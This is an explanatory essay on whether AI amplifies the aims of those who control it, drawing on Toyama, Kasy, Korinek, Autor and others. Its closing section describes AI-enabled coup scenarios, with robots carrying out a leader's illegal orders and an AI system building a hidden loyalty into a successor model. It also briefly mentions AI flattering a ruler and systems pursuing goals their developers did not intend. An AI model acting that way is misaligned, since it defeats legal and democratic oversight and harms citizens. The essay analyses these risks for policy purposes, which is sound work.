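# Does AI amplify the goals of those who control it, and can stronger governance change that?

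## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Companies, government agencies and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to judge job and loan applicants, trade on financial markets, recommend videos and support national defence. A common view of how this affects a society is that AI makes an institution, meaning any organisation with lasting rules and aims, better at reaching the aims it already has, but that nothing in the process makes human welfare the aim. On this view, AI will help a hospital treat more patients or an insurer refuse more claims, depending on what each wants, and the two may well run the same software.

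Amplification, the first part of the claim, means making the pursuit of an existing aim more effective without changing the aim. The second part is that adopting AI doesn't improve people's welfare by itself, which can be true even if nobody has bad intentions. If people's lives go better because an institution adopted AI, then on this view the institution already wanted that, its own aims happened to require it, or someone outside had the power to insist on it.

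### Who controls a hiring tool

A controller is a person or body that can decide what an AI system does, whether by building it, deploying or using it, or having power over those who do. For example, a program that ranks job applicants by their résumés has several controllers. The software firm that develops it chooses the training data and what a high score means. The employer that buys it decides which vacancies it covers and what score is low enough to reject an applicant. The employer's recruiter is the user, who enters the job requirements and can overrule the ranking, as far as the firm and the employer allow. The state can forbid some uses and require others. Applicants have the most at stake but are not controllers, because they decide none of this.

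These parties want different things from one ranking. The developer wants to sell licences. The employer wants capable staff at a low cost and no lawsuits. The recruiter may mostly want to get through the applications quickly, and a harsh cut-off that helps her do so can exclude a good engineer the employer would have wanted. A government may want lawful hiring or, if it is less scrupulous, a list of applicants who once joined a protest. So "those who control it" usually means several parties, and anyone who reports that AI served its controller's goals has to say which controller they mean. In *Aligned with Whom?*, which applies welfare economics to AI, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system. They concede in a footnote that a different party may do each of these things, as happens in the hiring case.

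### Objective, proxy and welfare

An objective is the measurable quantity that a system maximises, in training or in use. For the employer's ranking program, it might be the accuracy with which its scores predict the ratings that managers gave to earlier recruits. The economist Maximilian Kasy has built a theory of AI around who gets to choose the objective. The employer wants good workers, and the ratings are a proxy for that, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, as clicks are for satisfaction. If managers rated women lower than men for the same work, the program can predict the ratings perfectly and carry the managers' prejudice into every future vacancy.

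Korinek and Balwit describe three steps by which a controller's goals become an AI system's actions: she works out what she wants, she conveys it to the system, and the system acts on it. In their hiring example, the last step fails. A developer called Ted wants a screening tool free of racial bias and leaves race out of the data, but the tool uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its choices are still biased.

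Welfare is how well life goes for everyone affected, not only the controller or the customer. Economists represent it with a social welfare function, which gives each possible outcome a score. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's well-being, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ. The Rawlsian version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). Suppose one hiring system would leave three people at 10, 6 and 2, and a rival system would leave them at 6, 5 and 4. The first system is better on the utilitarian version, by 18 to 15, but the rival is better on the Rawlsian version, by 4 to 2. A vote can't always settle which outcome is best, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved that no general method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent ranking and meet a few mild conditions,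 unless it lets one person dictate the result.

The claim can be tested in the clearer cases even if "welfare" is a loose term. Korinek and Balwit need only a partial ranking of outcomes. People who disagree about whether outcome B is better than C may still all prefer A to both, and most people agree that saving lives is good and that discriminating against minorities is bad. A system that acts against such shared rankings fails society. Where people do disagree, there is no social preference for the system to violate, and the conflict has to be settled politically.

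### Aligned with the controller, or with society

A system is aligned to its controller when it reliably does what the controller intends. It is aligned to society when it serves the people it affects, whatever the controller intends. Misalignment, used without qualification, means that a system pursues something its controller did not intend.

Korinek and Balwit call the two kinds direct and social alignment, and illustrate the difference with two versions of one example. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first version, he is dismayed, and the system has failed him because he gave it too narrow a goal. In the second, he learns about the polarisation and carries on, so the system has done what he wanted while harming everyone else. The software and the damage are the same in both versions, and only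 Mark's intention differs. Better engineering therefore helps in the first version but not in the second, where he accepts the harm.

The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and whom nobody compensates. Some of these are acceptable. For example, most societies allow a firm to use AI to win customers from a competitor, even though this hurts the competitor. A controller who cared about everyone as much as about herself would close the gap, because her goals and society's would coincide. But relying on her good will is fragile. Korinek and Balwit warn that if she misreads what other people want, or if they change their minds, she has become a dictator, and without some democratic process nobody can correct her.

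### Accountability

Knowing a controller's aim is not enough to change it from outside. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, from a fine to the loss of a career. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because if they are impossible the actor has merely supplied information.

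This definition of accountability is deliberately narrow. An employer that announces that software ranks its applicants has been transparent. If it also consulted a panel of job-seekers before the launch, it has let them participate. But it is not yet accountable, because nobody can question it afterwards and impose consequences for a bad answer. A tribunal that could demand the reasons for a rejection, find discrimination and award damages would make it accountable. The body that judges need not be the one that punishes. Bovens includes ombudsmen and audit offices that expose failures and leave enforcement to parliament.

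Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI, using the Magna Carta as his model. In 1215 the English barons obtained a committee of twenty-five. Any four of its members could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force. With AI, the party responsible for the system would answer to a forum, which might be a regulator, a group that commissions an audit or, for policymakers, the electorate. Kun adds a last step that other accounts usually leave out, which is changing the system itself. Without this step, a fine that left the ranking program unchanged would meet the definition of accountability even though it didn't achieve the purpose.

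### Toyama's law of amplification

The amplifier idea is older than current AI systems and comes from work with much simpler technology. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, gave up research on machine vision to help start Microsoft's laboratory in Bangalore. For five years, he and his colleagues tried using computers, mobile phones and custom electronics to solve problems in schooling, farming, health care and government. He told Bergstein (2015), in *Putting Technology in Its Place*, that very few of some 50 projects worked well enough to be worth expanding. He told Hindi (2026) more bluntly, in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no impact on the world.

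One project comes close to a controlled comparison. University of Michigan News' *How well does technology solve social problems?* describes software that worked in one Indian school, where the principal supported it and the teacher was engaged, but failed when the team repeated the experiment in surrounding schools without such support. In 2015, Toyama described another project, in which his colleagues put a computer with fast internet in their office basement for the cleaners, technicians and guards to use as they liked. It ran for about ten hours a day, but only men used it, mostly to watch films, and their English did not measurably improve. One security guard, who was already taking an evening class in data entry, practised on the computer, earned his certificate and left for a better job.

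In *Geek Heresy* (2015), Toyama called the pattern the Law of Amplification. Newport quotes the wording in *Some Insights from a Geek's Heresy*: "Like a lever, technology amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions." Toyama had already explained how it works in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), where he called it a theory. He argued that technology multiplies what people are able and willing to do, rather than adding a fixed benefit.

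Suppose a well-run clinic does 10 units of good a week, a feeble one does 2, and a corrupt one does 3 units of harm. A technology that added 5 units to each would bring them to 15, 7 and 2, so even the corrupt clinic would do good. A technology that multiplied each by 3 would bring them to 30, 6 and −9. The gap between the well-run clinic and the feeble one would grow from 8 to 24 although both received the same technology, and the corrupt clinic would do more harm. Toyama points out that in practice they would not receive the same technology, because the rich can buy more and manufacturers design for customers who pay. Even with the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity, a university researcher would raise more than a poor farmer because of the researcher's education and contacts. People also differ in what they want to do with a computer.

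Toyama credits Philip Agre and Mark Warschauer as forerunners. Agre had argued that the internet changes nothing by itself but amplifies forces that might cause change. Warschauer had found that computers helped well-run schools but either did nothing for struggling ones or harmed them.

The multiplication implies that technology cannot repair an institution that lacks the will or the capacity to do good. Miller (2015), in *Kentaro Toyama*, reported a talk in which Toyama said that "Technology doesn't fix broken institutions" and that technology companies exist to make profits for shareholders, which their products reflect. His practical advice was to find an organisation that already succeeds, for instance against malaria, and help it do more. His best example is Digital Green, which trains mediators to show farmers videos of other farmers' methods and start a discussion. The Jester (2010),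 Toyama's blogging name, estimated in *Boston Review* that it was ten times as cost-effective as ordinary farm advice. The number of groups already giving good advice limited its spread, and supplying more cameras could not increase that number.

By 2023 he was applying the law to AI, with "no exception". His examples in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Toyama* (2023) are chatbots and face recognition. Chatbots help honest writers think and bad students cheat, while face recognition helps careful police forces catch suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people. It follows, he argues, that the human forces behind technology have to change, through law, culture and social norms, and that people should not look to technology itself for the cure.

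Toyama's evidence includes some 50 projects that he ran himself. Judging the partners' dedication after the results are in risks circularity, because if every success proves good intent and every failure proves its absence, nothing could count against the law. The school comparison is better evidence, because the software stayed the same while the staff differed. Randomised trials also help a little. Henry Reichman's review of the book, AAUP's *Challenging the Technological Quick Fix*, mentions a 2013 trial of over a thousand pupils in which those given laptops by lot did no better than the rest. That is evidence against a fixed benefit from technology, though it does not show that good teachers would have made the laptops useful. A respondent in the Boston Review forum thought the failure rate was irrelevant, since most projects in Silicon Valley also fail and what matters is the occasional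 big success. Toyama now says in his *Profile* that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part", a qualification that suits his evidence.

Pedro Ferreira, a reader of the Jester's blog, raised a harder problem. Every institution contains people who want different things, so it is unclear whose intent the technology magnifies. Where a militia rules over a frightened population, phones could strengthen either side and might eventually change who rules. Toyama had already told him that technology for the poor can help when the institution behind it is committed to them, but that does not quite resolve the problem. Amplification may change what an institution pursues without changing anyone's aims, by changing whose aims prevail inside it.

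The comparison with a lever also fits AI less well. The village internet centres that Toyama studied failed mostly because they lacked capable people, and a computer in 2005 could not make up for that. A system that writes, translates and tutors can supply some of the capacity that he said no machine could replace. It cannot supply an institution's will in the same way, so the part of his law about intent holds up better than the part about capacity. Unlike a lever, an AI system may also have an objective of its own that differs from its user's intention.

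### What would count for and against the claim

The claim that AI amplifies the goals of those who control it assumes that AI systems do what their controllers intend. If they often pursue things their controllers did not intend, even when the controllers try hard to prevent it, the claim is false as a general statement. That would still give no reason to expect AI to promote welfare instead.

Even if AI systems do obey their controllers, the claim matters little if controllers' aims rarely conflict with other people's welfare. A company that can profit only by pleasing well-informed customers, who could switch to a competitor, may serve them well without caring about them. Evidence for the claim includes documented cases in which an institution got what it wanted from an automated system and the people subject to it were worse off, while cases in which the pursuit of profit or votes spread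 the benefits widely are evidence against its more pessimistic versions.

Much depends on whether the people who control AI still need other people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, all of whom can bargain, stall or refuse. That gives employers and governments a reason to consider these people's interests even without good will. AI would remove that reason if it could do their work, unless the people who build and run the AI could still refuse.

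The remaining evidence concerns whether outsiders can correct a controller's aim. If a court, regulator or public assembly changed what a powerful system maximises, that would show they can. It would not refute Toyama's law, and he recommends such correction. If a company paid its fines and kept running the system unchanged, that would be evidence that outsiders can't correct its aim.

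## The view that AI serves whoever chooses its objective

Toyama traced what technology does back to people's intentions, but he did not explain how an intention gets into a machine. Maximilian Kasy, a professor of economics at Oxford who teaches the theory of machine learning and also studies inequality, explains that someone has to give an AI system a number to maximise, and whoever picks the number decides what the system is for. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) argues that the important conflicts over AI are between people who want different numbers maximised, and that films and technology executives distract from this by presenting the conflict as humans against machines.

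### From a reward to a conflict

Kasy calls the objective a reward and takes his definition of AI from a standard textbook. Given data x, an AI system chooses the action a that maximises

E[r | a, x],

where r is the reward and the whole expression is the reward to expect, on average, from taking action a when the data are x.

For the program that ranks job applicants, x is the application, the actions are to hire or reject, and the reward might be what the applicant adds to the firm's profits, minus her wage. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, shows that the best rule is then to hire everyone whose predicted contribution exceeds the wage. If the program predicts that an applicant will contribute €48,000 and the wage is €40,000, it hires her. Now suppose the employer also subtracts the expected cost of a union, and the data suggest a 30% chance that she would join one, at a cost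 to the firm of €30,000. Her predicted contribution falls by €9,000 to €39,000, so the program rejects her, although the employer changed only one term in the reward and used the same method. Kasy lists screening out likely union members among the ways firms already use AI.

His next premise is that people want different things, so almost any reward creates winners and losers. A social welfare function weighs one person's gain against another's loss. If the system changes the welfare of person i by a small amount dVᵢ, the change in social welfare is

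dF = ω₁dV₁ + ω₂dV₂ + … + ωₙdVₙ,

where the welfare weight ωᵢ is how much a small gain to person i counts. In his lecture slides, Kasy (2023), in *The political economy of AI*, adds that there is no objective way to pick these weights. But one can work backwards from a decision to the weights that would justify it, and he treats the result as a measure of whose interests prevail. The employer who rejected the likely union member gave her loss a weight of zero.

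This premise is true but supports little on its own. A scanner that finds tumours earlier also creates losers, such as the maker of the older scanner, and hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to ban it. The premise matters when the losses are large or fall on people who had no say.

The argument then turns to who gets to choose. Kasy's answer is whoever controls the inputs, which are data, computing power, expertise and energy. He calls them the means of prediction, after Marx's means of production. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, explains why so few organisations can afford enough of them to build a leading language model. Researchers at Google DeepMind estimated in 2022 that a model's prediction error L falls with its size N and the amount of training text D roughly as

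L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where A and B are constants and E is the error that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. With these exponents, halving the part of the error that depends on size takes a model nearly 8 times as large, and halving the part that depends on data takes about 12 times as much text. Only very rich organisations can buy progress at that rate. Kasy puts the money that OpenAI had raised by February 2026 at $57.9 billion, much of which went on computing power, and says that universities and other non-commercial bodies can no longer compete.

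This describes the developers of chatbots well, but it fits many of Kasy's other examples less well. Software that ranks job applicants or students often learns from small data sets, and Kasy himself says that simpler methods often do better than deep learning on these. A town council could train such a program on an ordinary computer, without a data centre. Its records and legal authority let it choose the objective. Kasy partly allows for this when he says that, more generally, people with social power set objectives, including those who run courts, schools and secret police forces. That wider version is easier to defend, but it comes close to saying that powerful people decide things, which isn't specific to AI.

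### Errors and objectives

Kasy concludes that most disputes about AI are about the objective, not errors in pursuing it. Computer scientists tend to look for an error. If a social network fills its feed with clickbait, they may say it maximises clicks today when it should maximise use over many months. Kasy replies with cases in which the system does what its owner wants, as with the polarising feed that Mark decided to keep. An employer profits from software that screens out applicants who care for children or elderly relatives, and an insurer profits from software that screens out people likely to become chronically ill. More accurate software would only exclude these people more reliably.

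Common tests of fairness can miss the problem. One of them, predictive parity, compares the average performance of people hired from two groups and counts a difference as unfair. If an employer could predict perfectly who would perform well and hired exactly those people, it would pass the test, because everyone hired from either group would perform well. It would pass even if bad schools had held one group back so much that the employer hired almost nobody from that group. Kasy objects that such tests detect departures from profit maximisation and count whatever remains as fair.

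Kasy supports the word "most" with examples, though, not a count. Errors are common too. He mentions the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's work on inaccurate and racially biased face recognition, and a police force gains nothing from a match to the wrong person. But if wrong matches harm only the innocent suspect, the force has little reason to buy a better system. A prediction error can therefore persist because the objective leaves out the people whom the error hurts. This supports Kasy's case, but it also means that many disputes are about both prediction errors and the choice of objective.

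### Who gets the most out of it

Kasy explains how a controller's aim enters the system. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are more concerned with how much AI increases the controller's power to pursue that aim. In an interview with Jacobsen about their book, *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders called AI a power-magnifying technology because it carries out one person's command with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than any person could. For example, an official looking for overpaid benefits could have a program compare every claimant's tax, housing and travel records overnight and look for patterns that no clerk would notice. Even a small part of this work would once have required a large staff.

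Sanders thinks that people with little power can benefit from AI as well. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write a bill about water meters and pipes, which became what Sanders calls the first law known to have been written by AI. Sanders's colleagues in Massachusetts are testing AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals. But the ruler of Dubai has promised to use AI to plan legislation for a whole society, and Sanders points out that no future version of ChatGPT will let him do the same. Sanders lacks the ruler's authority to turn a draft into law. This is close to Toyama's multiplication, applied to political power.

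Schneier adds that the gap can widen over time, because people who gain power from a technology use that power to change the law in ways that protect them. He says this already happened with social media. If he is right, whoever chooses the objective today also has some influence over who may choose it later.

*Power and Progress* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, draws on a thousand years of history to argue that technology has no fixed direction. In the book's account, the people with the power to steer technology decide which work machines take over and which work they improve, and ordinary workers benefited when they had enough power to demand a share of the gains. The labour economist David Autor, in his review of *The Means of Prediction* (2026), mentions *Power and Progress* as another book that puts political economy at the centre of the debate.

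One reason is that wages depend, as Kasy also explains, on how much an additional worker would add to output. That amount can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose ten packers in a warehouse ship 1,000 parcels a day and an eleventh would add 80. After the owner installs robots, the ten ship 1,500, but an eleventh would add only 30. Output per worker has risen by half, yet the owner has less reason to pay for another packer. Better hand tools might have raised output by less but made the eleventh packer worth more. The owner chooses between robots and tools by comparing profits, and counts the packers' wages only as a cost.

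### The objective that companies already have

Asking who chose an AI's objective suggests that the person was free to choose another one. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, doubts that executives have that freedom. He borrows the novelist Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs", which society has told to raise profits and shareholder value. Boards and executives are supposed to restrain them, but their companies pay them in stock options, so they too are rewarded for raising shareholder value. His main example is Purdue Pharma, which lobbied to limit the risk warnings on its opioid OxyContin and marketed the drug as non-addictive. The company eventually faced consequences, but only after most of the damage was done. O'Reilly expects AI systems to inherit the objectives of the corporations that build and own them.

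In his slides for *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) similarly compares AI to governments, corporations and markets, earlier artificial entities that let people cooperate on a huge scale but developed "interests of their own". On this account, looking for a person whose goals the AI serves may be misleading. A manager who removed the outrage from a profitable feed, for example, might lose her job to someone who would put it back.

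That probably goes too far. Companies under the same pressure treat their customers and staff very differently, so managers must have some room to choose. O'Reilly himself assumes this when he recommends that companies pursue several goals and treat profit as a constraint. He compares money to fuel, which a driver needs although the trip "is not a tour of gas stations". A company could design an AI system's reward the same way, for instance by maximising the quality of its advice as long as the service covers its costs. Few would do so unprompted, for the reasons O'Reilly gives in his account of executive pay.

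### When profit serves welfare, and when it doesn't

Pursuing profit also promotes welfare when customers can judge the product, can switch to a competitor and are almost the only people the product affects, as with a translation app. The two goals diverge when one of these conditions fails.

The clearest failure is an externality. For example, neither the advertiser nor the user pays for the damage that a feed full of outrage does to public debate. Often the person the system evaluates isn't the customer. When an employer buys ranking software, an applicant it wrongly rejects can't switch to a competing product.

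Market power can also make a company's interests differ from those of its users. People join a social network because their friends are on it, and they can rarely arrange for everyone to leave together. The company can therefore collect more data than users would like, up to the point where they would be better off leaving. Kasy calls such networks "artificial natural monopolies" because the companies could let users of different networks contact each other, as telephone companies do, but choose to prevent it.

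AI can also let a firm take more from each customer. Suppose a ride costs a platform €8 to provide, and one passenger would pay up to €16 and another up to €13. If the platform must charge both the same price, it earns the most at €13. It makes €10, and the first passenger pays €3 less than she would have been willing to. If it can tell from its data what each would pay, it charges them €16 and €13 and makes €13. Both passengers still get their ride, so the total gain is the same, but all of it now goes to the platform.

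The last way is more specific to machine learning, because one person's data can reveal things about others. Suppose an insurer offers 10,000 patients €50 each for their medical records, and learns from them to recognise the 3,000 who are at high risk of a disease. It then charges those 3,000 an extra €400 a year. A high-risk patient who refused to sell would miss out on the €50 and still pay the €400, because the insurer could learn the pattern from the other records and tell from her age, weight and family history that she fits it. So everyone sells, and the high-risk patients end the first year €350 worse off.

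Privacy rights don't prevent this. Computer scientists have a strict standard called differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing one person's record should hardly change what anyone can learn from a database. If X and X′ are two databases that differ in one record, and M is the procedure that produces a report from them, then for every set S of possible reports

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ S).

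With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about a tenth. The insurer could meet this standard and still learn which traits predict the disease, because it needs the pattern across patients, not any one patient's record. Kasy infers that only collective decisions about data can deal with such harms. That is too strong, since a law could forbid insurers to base prices on health without restricting the data. But he is right that letting each patient decide about her own record would not help.

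### A benefits agency buys a better model

To see what better AI does when the objective stays the same, suppose a benefits agency has 100,000 claimants, 2,000 of whom owe it €3,000 each. A model picks out claimants for the agency to check. Each check costs the agency €100, and each person wrongly flagged suffers harm worth €500, for instance because her payments stop while she proves she owes nothing. The agency can search widely, flagging 10,000 people and finding 1,500 of the debtors, or narrowly, flagging 2,000 and finding 800.

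The wide search recovers €4.5 million and costs €1 million in checks, so the agency nets €3.5 million. The narrow search nets €2.2 million, so the agency picks the wide one. But the wide search also flags 8,500 people who owe nothing, causing them €4.25 million in harm. With such harm included, the wide search is worse than no search, while the narrow one still does some good. The agency then buys a better model, which finds 1,800 debtors in a wide search and 1,200 in a narrow one.

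| Model and search | Wrongly flagged | Agency's net gain | Harm to the wrongly flagged | Gain after counting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, wide | 8,500 | €3.5m | €4.25m | −€0.75m |
| Old model, narrow | 1,200 | €2.2m | €0.6m | €1.6m |
| Better model, wide | 8,200 | €4.4m | €4.1m | €0.3m |
| Better model, narrow | 800 | €3.4m | €0.4m | €3.0m |

The agency still picks the wide search. It earns €0.9 million more than before, and 300 fewer innocent people come under suspicion, so the better model helped both sides somewhat. But it would have helped more in a narrow search, so the welfare lost by choosing the wide one rises from €2.35 million to €2.7 million. This happens because the agency doesn't count the harm to innocent people when it chooses. It doesn't require greed, since the money goes back to the public.

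The full count also depends on a value judgement. It includes the repaid money as a gain to the public but leaves out the debtor's loss, on the grounds that the money wasn't hers. Someone who thought €3,000 mattered more to a poor family than to the treasury would judge both searches more harshly, especially the wide one.

In terms of Kasy's welfare weights, the agency's objective would have to change only a little. With the old model, the narrow search comes out ahead once the agency treats each euro of harm to the wrongly flagged as a loss of at least 36 cents to itself. With the better model, 28 cents is enough. If a law made the agency pay €180 to everyone it wrongly flagged, or €140 with the better model, it would choose the narrow search to protect its own budget. Kasy means this kind of pressure when he says that reformers need leverage over the finances of whoever chooses the objective.

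The example supports Kasy's argument only up to a point, because the harm comes from mistakes and better AI can eventually resolve the conflict. A perfect model would flag only the 2,000 debtors, so the agency would net €5.8 million and no innocent person would suffer. The insurer's patients, by contrast, are harmed when the insurer predicts their illness correctly. Whether better technology will help therefore depends on whether the harm comes from wrong predictions or correct ones.

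A real agency would also struggle to quantify the harm. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), a paper about using AI to design taxes, notes that systems based on reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards, disregard anything outside their goal function unless someone adds a constraint. Kasy compares this with paying teachers by their pupils' test results, which leads them to neglect whatever the test leaves out. His example from the welfare state is software that matches unemployed people to jobs. If an employment office maximises the share of proposed matches that end in a job, and penalises people who refuse, it may push skilled workers into jobs far below their training while its figures look excellent. The neglect of everything else may worsen as the system gets better at maximising what the office measures,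 and Kasy concludes that institutions should sometimes not use such systems at all.

### Is any of this about AI?

Autor agrees with most of the diagnosis but raises an obvious objection. Firms use data, expertise and energy to make many products, and customers don't buy the ones they dislike. He asks why AI would need a political economy when products such as breakfast cereal don't.

In Autor's reading, Kasy's book compares AI development to enclosure, in which landowners turned common land into private property. Enclosure made large landowners richer and small farmers poorer. AI developers, the argument goes, have done something similar with the encyclopaedia entries, forum answers, photographs, journalism and fiction that people put online over decades, mostly without pay and without imagining this use. Customers can judge the finished chatbot, but by then developers have already taken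 the work that went into it, and the people who made that work have no part in the sale.

Autor considers the objection that training AI on people's data, unlike enclosing common land, leaves the data where people put them. He thinks this makes no practical difference if machines trained on the data are about to replace the illustrators, translators and reporters who produced them. That is a fair point about their incomes, but it weakens the comparison with enclosure. A villager who lost the common could no longer graze her cow, whereas a translator can still read everything she could read before. She may lose customers, but workers have lost customers to new machines many times without anyone enclosing anything. The comparison works better as a point about consent. Autor says that enclosure was good for farm productivity, bad for the distribution of wealth, and almost entirely undemocratic.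 He thinks that AI could bring large benefits and still be bad for the distribution of wealth and undemocratic.

Enclosure also has little to do with the benefits agency, which uses its own records. The market test fails there for the simpler reason that claimants aren't customers and can't take their claims elsewhere.

Autor says Kasy doesn't fully address whether these arguments are specific to AI or apply to concentrated corporate power in general. Much of the diagnosis is clearly general. Companies profited from harmful products such as opioids and fossil fuels without any machine learning, and economists worried about monopolies and pollution long before they worried about algorithms. Kasy said in his 2023 slides that AI is more than another change in what firms can produce, because it chooses actions to maximise a reward and someone has to control that reward. But that description also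 fits a sales manager with a quarterly target fairly well.

AI does seem distinctive in two ways. Machine learning relies on what one person's data reveal about others, so the usual remedy of letting people decide what to share does not work. More encouragingly, an AI system's objective is written down. A regulator could read what recruitment software maximises, whereas it is hard to prove what a committee of recruiters wanted. Kasy told the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, that anyone who runs an automated decision system should have to disclose its objective, as a first step towards letting the people it affects help to choose it. Autor compares this with traffic rules, since people can decide who should have right of way at a crossing without knowing how an engine works.

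The rest of the diagnosis could apply to companies in general and still be right. But that would suggest that many of the remedies already exist in competition, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law, and that a new law specifically for AI needs a further reason.

### Does a chatbot have one measurable reward?

Kasy's definition suits a program that ranks applicants. He argues that it also suits a chatbot, though this is less obvious because a chatbot can do tasks as different as writing a poem and explaining a diagnosis. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then train it further to produce answers that human raters mark as helpful or harmless, and sometimes to solve mathematics and programming problems with known answers. In his account, the model's reward during training is a weighted combination of how well it predicts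 text and how highly people rate its answers. He thinks the owner's values enter mostly through the ratings, because the company sets the criteria, and he cites the far-right posts of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok.

This is a roughly accurate description of training, since each stage has a number that the developer chose. But an outsider learns much less from that number than in the hiring case. Hardly anyone objects to predicting the next word, and a developer who published its objective as "answers that raters consider helpful" would disclose almost nothing. The company's aims are in the instructions to the raters, the choice of examples and many small decisions about which answers to discourage. A public debate about the objective would have to include all of these, so it would be harder than Autor's comparison with a crossing suggests.

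Users also bring their own aims. A tenant can have a chatbot draft a complaint, and her landlord can have the same chatbot draft the reply. Through training, the developer determines what the chatbot will refuse and how it tends to answer, but the tenant and landlord each choose what to use it for. The question "Who gets to pick the objective?" therefore has at least two answers, the developer and the user, and Kasy's argument applies mainly to the limits and habits that the developer sets for all users.

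The philosopher Juncheng Tao (2026) raises a more serious objection in *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*. What a system learns may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. A model trained to predict exam results may rely on a coincidence in the data that nobody noticed. Even if its developers publish the objective, the code and every parameter, people may be unable to tell why it made a particular decision. Developers use rewards to shape a system during training, but two systems could earn the same reward and then behave differently in a situation that training never covered.

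Kasy doesn't have a good answer to this. When the Stone Center asked him whether people might ever face something like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, he said no, because "ultimately, it's all about a number that some human picks". That doesn't follow, because a person can pick the number and still get a system that pursues something else, or one that pursues the number in a way she would have forbidden had she thought of it. His own warning about teachers and test scores is an example of the second problem. This doesn't undermine his argument that the choice of objective is political, but his confidence that the chooser gets what she chose needs evidence about how these systems behave.

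Tao also thinks systems that produce text and images can change the public that is supposed to control them. Kasy's welfare calculations, like most of economics, take what people want as given and measure how well a technology satisfies it. A chatbot that talks to millions of people every day may alter what they want, including what they want from AI. If its owner influenced that change, letting those people vote on the chatbot's objective would be a weaker check than it appears.

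## The view that AI will free a few people from needing the rest

Much of the pressure on the people who control AI works through something they need. For example, a law that made the benefits agency compensate everyone it wrongly flagged would work because the agency has a budget to protect. Some researchers expect AI to end such pressure by doing the work of the people who exert it. Their view goes further than Toyama's account of amplification, in which technology makes people better at what they already intend. They think rulers and owners could start treating people much worse without any change in their own goals.

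### What rulers need people for

Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that states have always depended on labour. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but the essay gives only his own views. Rulers need enough people to cooperate as soldiers and police who use force, officials who run the state, and workers whose taxes pay for both. Ball thinks autonomous weapons may soon replace the soldiers, software could do much of the officials' work, and the output of data centres could fund the state in place of taxes on wages. People might still vote but lose their influence, because nobody in power would need to bargain with them.

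Suppose a ruler cares only about the money left in her treasury. People's work produces €100 billion a year, and she taxes it at 30%. A programme of schools and clinics costs €6 billion and raises what people produce by a quarter, which brings in another €7.5 billion in tax, so she pays for it. AI then takes over most work. The economy grows to €200 billion, but people's work accounts for only €20 billion of that, and the same programme would now raise tax revenue by just €1.5 billion. She closes the schools and clinics because they would cost €4.5 billion more than they brought in, even though her treasury now takes in €60 billion a year, ten times their cost.

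By the same figures, keeping them open would take little good will. The programme used to cost a fifth of her basic revenue and now costs a tenth, so a ruler who cared about her people even slightly might well keep paying. The argument therefore establishes that most people's welfare would depend on how she happened to feel about them, but not that they would be poor.

The wider historical record supports the argument less clearly than this example does. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in England, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe responded to a labour shortage by binding peasants to the land, so being needed helped people only where they could also refuse. Modern democracies also look after many people whose labour nobody needs, such as the very old and the severely disabled. Votes, family ties and moral conviction protect these people,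 and all three could outlast the need for workers. But votes protect people only if officials, judges and police officers enforce the result against a leader who rejects it, and AI might take over these jobs too.

Even a ruler with enormous formal power currently depends on what officials choose to tell him. A column in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials withhold bad news from Xi Jinping and sometimes invent good news to please him. An AI system with no career to protect might tell him the truth and so remove an old weakness of one-man rule. But it might flatter him instead if its developers had trained it to please.

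### Coups without accomplices

Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out of the way. But the soldiers in those battalions can still refuse to take part or warn someone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would let a leader stage a coup without them, even in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, which they considered far beyond the AI of 2025.

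One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. In one scenario described by Davidson and his co-authors, a country in a tense stand-off with a rival hurriedly buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. A coup could follow even if nobody had planned one when the army bought the robots. As safeguards, the researchers recommend law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders, and buying from several suppliers so that no one person commands enough machines to seize power.

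But the law may not be strict enough. In another scenario, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The system will then build a hidden loyalty into the company's next model when asked, if no law forbids it.

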